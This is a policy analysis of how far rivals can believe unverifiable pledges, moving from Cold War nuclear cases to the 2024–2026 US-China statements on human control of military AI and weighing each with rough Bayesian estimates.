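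Fuhrmann's (2015) conference paper, *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, examined three signals that ought to be informative when they come from states with at least one plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium. A leader might say publicly that he wanted the bomb, which would invite sanctions or worse. A state might formally commit not to acquire nuclear weapons, most obviously by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepting its inspectors. Or it might spend heavily on nuclear power stations, which a government interested only in bombs would not need.

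None of the three had a statistically significant relationship with how often other countries targeted these states in military disputes. States led by former rebels, however, were significantly more likely to become targets, which Fuhrmann attributes to such leaders' reputation for being aggressive and unreliable.

Fuhrmann found no effect of inspected treaty commitments on disputes, but that is compatible with a fairly large effect on opinions, so it doesn't show that a bare certificate is hopeless. He inferred beliefs from disputes instead of measuring them, and a government may be convinced that a neighbor wants the bomb and still not threaten it, because the neighbor is too strong or has a powerful ally. In one of his own examples, the signal seems to have worked. Many observers in Moscow and Washington were anxious about West Germany's nuclear intentions until it ratified the treaty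 in 1975, and regarded the question as settled afterward.

A rival's response to a pledge does not reliably show whether it believed the pledge. In December 1985, Reagan concluded that the United States would have to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, so he would have refused to join Gorbachev's testing moratorium even if he had trusted him completely. Historians who count refusals as disbelief will therefore underestimate how often rivals believe pledges. They would overestimate it if they counted arms cuts as belief, since Soviet officials cut their arsenal in 1991 to save money.

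### When words helped

Two promises Khrushchev made early in 1958 come close to a controlled comparison. On January 6 he announced that he would cut his armed forces by 300,000. The State Department scoffed, because Western intelligence had no way to verify the cut. On March 31 the Soviet Union announced that it was suspending nuclear tests. It had not yet tested underground, so the United States could monitor the suspension on its own. By the end of the year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing, and the pause lasted almost three years.

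Larson, who describes both episodes, concludes that the Americans believed announcements of specific actions more readily than declarations of general intent, provided they could check whether the action had taken place. The comparison is imperfect because Eisenhower already disliked testing and the public was worried about fallout, which also made the Americans more receptive to the second promise.

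Vague promises often did harm. At Yalta in 1945 the Allies promised Eastern Europe governments "broadly representative of all democratic elements" but did not define the phrase. Stalin installed communists, Truman accused him of breaking his word, and the quarrel made both sides more suspicious than they might have been without a declaration. Larson thinks the Basic Principles Agreement had a similar effect in the 1970s. Each side read the rules to its own advantage and then felt cheated. A rival that misread "appropriate levels of human judgment" might likewise wrongly conclude that it had been lied to.

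Larson makes an exception for some symbolic statements. In November 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Neither side changed its weapons or plans, and a government preparing to attack could have signed the same statement. She nevertheless finds that it reassured each country that the other was not planning to strike. A sceptic would say that the reassurance came from the summit rather than the statement. The statement may also have been more than cheap talk because it undercut hardliners in Reagan's own administration, which would fit Bowen's account.

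The most successful declarations in the collection by Krepon and colleagues are those of Argentina and Brazil in the 1980s. Their new civilian presidents issued joint statements on nuclear policy, sometimes at plants that had until recently been secret, and the two countries gradually ended their nuclear rivalry. But the presidents also opened those plants to each other, giving some of the access that a self-certifying state withholds, so their success is little evidence of what declarations can achieve alone.

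Bidgood and Revill draw practical advice from Nixon's renunciation, Gorbachev's moratorium and Bush's initiatives. A government that wants its promise believed should tell the rival privately before it tells the press. It should choose measures that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, explain their exact scope, and show that it has carried them out even if the rival does not respond. Rivals are more likely to reciprocate when both sides are at a similar stage of modernizing their forces, preferably near the end. The United States was in the middle of a buildup when Gorbachev announced his moratorium in 1985, but both countries had largely finished theirs by the time of Bush's initiatives in 1991.

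Military AI does poorly on most of this list. Armed forces are still buying and improving these systems, so a promise of restraint would come in conditions closer to those of 1985 than those of 1991. A rule about who approves a strike is also easier to reverse than the destruction of a warhead. The easiest advice for a certifying government to follow is to brief its rival in private first. That would keep the declaration from looking like a stunt, but a government that is lying could do the same.

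Another problem with the list is that Bush's promise may have worked because relations were already good. Bidgood and Revill accept that a fair amount of trust has to exist before a rival interprets such signals correctly. As Bayes' rule would suggest, declarations tend to work best between governments that already trust each other and so have the least need for them.

### The pledges nobody studies

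Most of these cases became famous because something dramatic happened, so they are not a representative sample. Suppose governments made 100 unverifiable pledges, kept 70 and broke 30. Exposed violations make news more often than kept pledges do, so historians might write about 15 of the broken pledges and only 7 of the kept ones. A reader would conclude that about two thirds of pledges were broken, when the true figure was 30 percent. The bias can also run the other way, because an undiscovered lie is counted as a kept pledge. The Soviet biological weapons program, for example, might still be secret if the Soviet Union had survived.

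The famous cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating *q*. They do show that it is not zero, even for solemn treaties, and that governments sometimes reject true promises. Bidgood and Revill warn that three American and Soviet examples cannot support general conclusions, and Krepon and Drezin say much the same about the four pairs of countries in their volume. Less prominent arrangements might point to a different conclusion. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, with no verification, and both have refrained from nuclear tests since 1998, though no treaty between them requires it. Rabia Akhtar, who discusses these examples in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, thinks they are valuable because they gain time and make some behavior predictable, even where they do not lead to wider agreements.

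Nearly all of the historical pledges concerned weapons or explosions, which leave physical traces, and none concerned how carefully soldiers supervise a machine. The evidence is also lopsided, because American archives are open and researchers have mostly asked how Washington read Moscow. An American official drafting a certificate would instead want to know how Chinese leaders read American promises. The closest evidence on that question, Rogov's remarks about the Soviet military and Nixon's renunciation, is not encouraging.

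## What the American and Chinese statements of 2024 to 2026 conveyed

The American and Chinese governments have had little practice reading each other's promises about AI. On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included these points in their accounts of the meeting.

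The nuclear pledge has definite content, because a computer that launched a missile on its own would break it. No government would call its own program imprudent, so the promise of prudence has almost no definite content.

The nuclear pledge fits the view that rivals can believe each other where their interests overlap. Neither president would gain if software started a nuclear war, and a leader who handed over that decision would be giving up his own power. But for the same reasons, each side probably expected the other to keep people in control even before the Lima meeting. Suppose an American analyst was already 95 percent sure that China would do so, and thought that half of the governments without such control would make the pledge anyway. The pledge would raise her estimate only to about 97 percent.

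The pledge also covers only the decision, not the information behind it. If a president had six minutes to respond to a software-generated warning of 40 incoming missiles, a human would still be making the decision, as the pledge requires. This is close to the danger that the retired general Jack Shanahan considers most serious.

The Lima statement did not bind Biden's successor, who took office nine weeks later. In December 2024, Congress made the American commitment slightly more durable. It declared in the annual defense act, as a statement of policy, that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. A statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition, though, and China is not known to have a comparable law.

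### The declaration in Spain

In February 2026, 85 countries attended the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 endorsed its closing declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

The declaration was not binding. Its 20 principles covered human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, testing and the training of operators. Endorsing governments also agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only where each judged this consistent with its national security.

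The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible restrictions but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. If he is right, talk cannot do much. But a prisoner's dilemma doesn't seem to explain the refusal to endorse the text, since the text restricted nobody.

### The incident channel

Trump and Xi dealt with AI mostly in bilateral meetings, first in Beijing in May and then in Washington in September. In July, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China was willing to work with the United States to implement the two leaders' "important consensus" on AI (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus*, 2026). He was probably referring to the Beijing meeting. He named no commitment, so his remark could not have helped an American analyst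 assess Chinese weapons.

The Washington summit produced more definite commitments. On September 26 both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House added that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The promise to meet by November is modest, but anyone can check whether the two sides kept it.

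An incident channel could help a rival judge certificates, even though it certifies nothing itself, because it gives governments a way to admit mistakes, and admissions are usually easier to believe than reassurances. Suppose an American ship records a Chinese drone behaving erratically, and that governments with good oversight would report such an incident through the channel 80 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for governments with poor oversight. If Washington initially put the probability that China complies at 0.40, a Chinese report would raise it to 0.73 and silence would lower it to 0.14.

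The percentages are invented, and a shrewd government with poor oversight would report whatever it thought its rival had already seen. It is also unclear how far the channel covers weapons. "AI-related incidents" could mean runaway civilian models, which worried both governments in 2026, and a navy might prefer to report a stray drone through military crisis lines or not at all.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

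On November 19, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The claim that they had reached an understanding on military AI comes from an interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave to the business channel CNBC the next day. As quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent described the understanding in three ways:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes;
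- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions";
- no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

These are very different promises. A drone that chose and destroyed a truck without human approval would break the promise about any military decision. It would not break the promise about major operations if a general had ordered the offensive, even if software had chosen every target. The promise about major operations would also have allowed the strike on the school in Minab, since people decided to go to war with Iran.

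According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese state news agency presented this as Xi's view, not as something he and Trump had agreed, and did not mention weapons. It did report an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship. The remarks it attributed to Trump were about bilateral ties and Taiwan.

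Xi had also used his phrase before. At the White House in September, he called for AI to stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs on the technology, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). An American official who heard the phrase again in Shenzhen had no reason to think that Chinese weapons policy had changed.

None of this shows that Bessent was wrong, since Xinhua published its report before he spoke and summaries of summits leave a lot out. But a smaller discrepancy gives some reason for caution about American summaries. According to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said after the September summit that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Two months later, Xinhua's English report from Shenzhen still used "artificial intelligence". This may be a translator's habit,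 or Beijing may have thought it was agreeing to the name of a meeting. Either way, the two governments can come away from a summit with different ideas of what they agreed, and a disagreement about drones would matter more than one about vocabulary.

No joint text of the military AI understanding seems to have appeared. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), on November 20, but it is only the U.S. government's account.

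The two governments did agree on a text about something else that day, a "peace declaration" issued with Vladimir Putin. It repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date for it (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). The rest dealt with United Nations reform, fuel supplies and international courts, according to Croucher, who thought the declaration probably belonged "in the trash" (2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*).

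The peace declaration shows that a joint text is not much of an achievement in itself. But even one agreed sentence on military AI would settle whether the promise was Bessent's broad version or his narrow one.

### Five questions about each statement

On any theory of credibility, some facts about a statement matter more than its tone. The table compares the statements on wording, publication, shared interests, the visibility of a breach and any accompanying sacrifice. It leaves out the Beijing consensus because Lin gave no wording to assess.

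| Statement | Could a specific act break it? | Did both powers publish it? | Do their interests overlap? | Would others see a breach? | Did anyone pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima: human control of nuclear use | Yes | Yes | Largely | Perhaps, after a launch | No |
| Spain: principles for military AI | Mostly not | Neither endorsed it | Partly | Rarely | No |
| Washington: incident channel | Yes, if a government didn't use it | Yes | Largely | Sometimes, by the other government | Very little |
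| Shenzhen: humans in military decisions | Depends on the version | Only an American official described it | Partly | Rarely | No |

As the last column shows, neither government is known to have given up a weapon, a deposit or a budget to support any of these statements. Anyone who believes declarations only when a sacrifice accompanies them therefore has no reason to believe these. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, but this imposed a sacrifice on China and gave Beijing no evidence about who supervises American drones.

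Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the understanding because it had "nothing to do with competition". This is plausible for the narrow version, which aims to prevent accidents, but much less plausible for the broad one, which would slow each side's weapons in combat.

Fear of punishment is a weak reason to believe the Shenzhen understanding, because a government can be punished for breaking a promise only if people know what it promised. If an American drone picked its own target, the Pentagon could say that the attack was not "major", or that the Treasury secretary does not set its rules. Xi would risk even less at home if Chinese officials and the public had never read about the promise. But in Lima both governments endorsed nearly the same sentence, so each could at least quote it to the other.

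Shenzhen should change a rival's mind very little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose Washington puts the probability that China properly supervises its military AI at 0.40. Every government that does so would accept an unwritten understanding about human involvement, and so would perhaps 95 percent of those that don't, because there would be no written commitment to cite against them. Washington's estimate would then rise to 0.41.

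### Whether reluctance is evidence

Governments have often declined to make flattering but non-binding promises, contrary to what sceptics assume. At the summit in Spain, 50 of the 85 countries did not endorse a non-binding declaration. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear use, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. China did not make the pledge until November, and it is not obvious why it waited if the pledge had no consequences.

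Making these statements may have had drawbacks. Chinese commanders may have wanted to keep their options open, or Xi may have expected Washington to hold him to the pledge later. If either is true, some non-complying governments would refuse to certify, which would make certificates more informative than the sceptics think.

But China also had reasons to hold back unrelated to human control. Renshaw and Hunnicutt note that it has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan. A Chinese official who had no objection to keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons could still have worried that saying so to the Americans would be a first step toward formal nuclear talks.

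The three REAIM summits provide a rough test, since they put similar questions to both powers.

| Summit | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | A general call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | A more detailed blueprint | Endorsed | Declined |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 20 principles | Declined | Declined |

China accepted the vaguest text and declined the two more specific ones, but the detail may not be what deterred it. In September 2024 it declined the Seoul blueprint, which included a passage on human control in the use of nuclear weapons, and two months later it accepted a similar idea in Lima. China may have objected to something else in the blueprint. It may also have preferred a promise between two presidents to a document drafted by America's allies. It could have declined the blueprint for either reason without having doubts about human control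 itself.

The American refusal in Spain is even harder to read as an admission of poor oversight. Directive 3000.09 was in force and in most respects required more of the Pentagon than the declaration did. The obvious change since Seoul was the new president. At a summit in Paris a year before the Spanish one, the Trump administration had also refused to sign a statement on mostly civilian AI, which China did sign. Vice President JD Vance warned there against excessive regulation. Delegates in Spain also blamed strained relations between the United States and its European allies, which made some other countries hesitate too.

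An analyst in Beijing could still suspect that the United States refused to endorse the principles at the summit in Spain because it was loosening its own rules. The Pentagon had changed its definition of Responsible AI only a month earlier. This motive would explain the refusal as well as a general dislike of multilateral statements would.

China's delay may also have been a bargaining tactic. A government can withhold a promise that a rival badly wants to hear, hoping to get something in return, even if it would lose nothing by making the promise. In that case, the delay would show that Washington valued the promise, not that Beijing found it burdensome.

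Governments may hold back from a pledge for many reasons, so reluctance is only weak evidence that the pledge would constrain them. Suppose an analyst begins with even odds that a pledge would constrain a government. She thinks the government would hold back 80 percent of the time if the pledge would constrain it, and 60 percent of the time if it would not, because of quarrels over the forum or attempts to bargain. If the government holds back, she should raise her estimate from 50 percent to only 57 percent.

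Even a real burden on signing would not make signatures informative if it deterred careful governments as much as careless ones. A careful defense ministry might ask its lawyers to check every principle against every weapon and decide that signing was too much trouble, while a careless one might sign without reading the text. If careful and careless governments had both endorsed the Spanish declaration at the overall rate of 41 percent, rivals could not have used an endorsement to judge whether a government was careful, even though fewer than half endorsed it.

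The sentence missing from Xinhua's report may be the most interesting case of reluctance. A promise to keep humans in military decisions would have made China look responsible, and Xinhua could have published it in a single line. Xi's general remark about human control of AI may have brought much of the same credit without committing the army to anything. That would suggest Beijing sees some disadvantage in a military promise. Alternatively, the two leaders may have discussed the subject briefly, and the Americans may have thought they had settled more than the Chinese did.

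### What analysts would add

Few analysts think the statements are worth much on their own. Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported that Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, welcomed the peace declaration's repetition of the 1985 statement but told Reuters that "we need much more than rhetoric". CBS News reported that analysts saw no major breakthrough at the September summit but thought the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating. Before the Beijing meeting, the R Street Institute had similarly favored crisis channels over signed limits.

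Some of the more specific ideas come from an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Participants have suggested that the American and Chinese governments agree on which AI-enabled military actions are dangerous, notify each other before exercises that use AI, and decide in advance how to contact each other when a system does something its operators did not intend. They have also discussed putting nuclear command networks off limits to AI-enabled attacks.

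Agreed definitions would help most with the Shenzhen understanding, because the two sides would have to choose between "any" decision and "major" operations. They might find that they disagree. That would be awkward for both leaders, but it would be better to discover the disagreement during talks than after a drone had fired.

Rivals can partly check notices of exercises. They can often see an exercise by satellite or from ships, so a government that failed to announce one would risk getting caught. But they can't easily see whether the drones in it were choosing their own targets, so a government could announce the exercise and omit the part its rival cared about. Over several years, honest notices might improve a government's reputation for honesty about small matters, but this would be only modest evidence that it would be honest about large ones.

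A procedure for reporting accidents would build on the incident channel from September. It would be more useful if it specified which kinds of military incident each side had to report and by when, since failing to report one on time would then be a breach.

None of these ideas requires inspectors, so they avoid the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections reveal other secrets. But without inspectors, none would show whether an officer had a real chance to reject a target. The scholars also cannot speak for their armed forces. A Tsinghua professor may know what the foreign ministry would accept but have little idea what the army has already built.

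Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, AsiaOne reported. If they published a joint statement there, it would probably be closer to Bessent's narrow version, because promising that software will not start a war would not slow either side in fighting one. Such a promise would be fairly easy to believe, and it would leave each side free to let its drones choose their own targets once fighting had begun.
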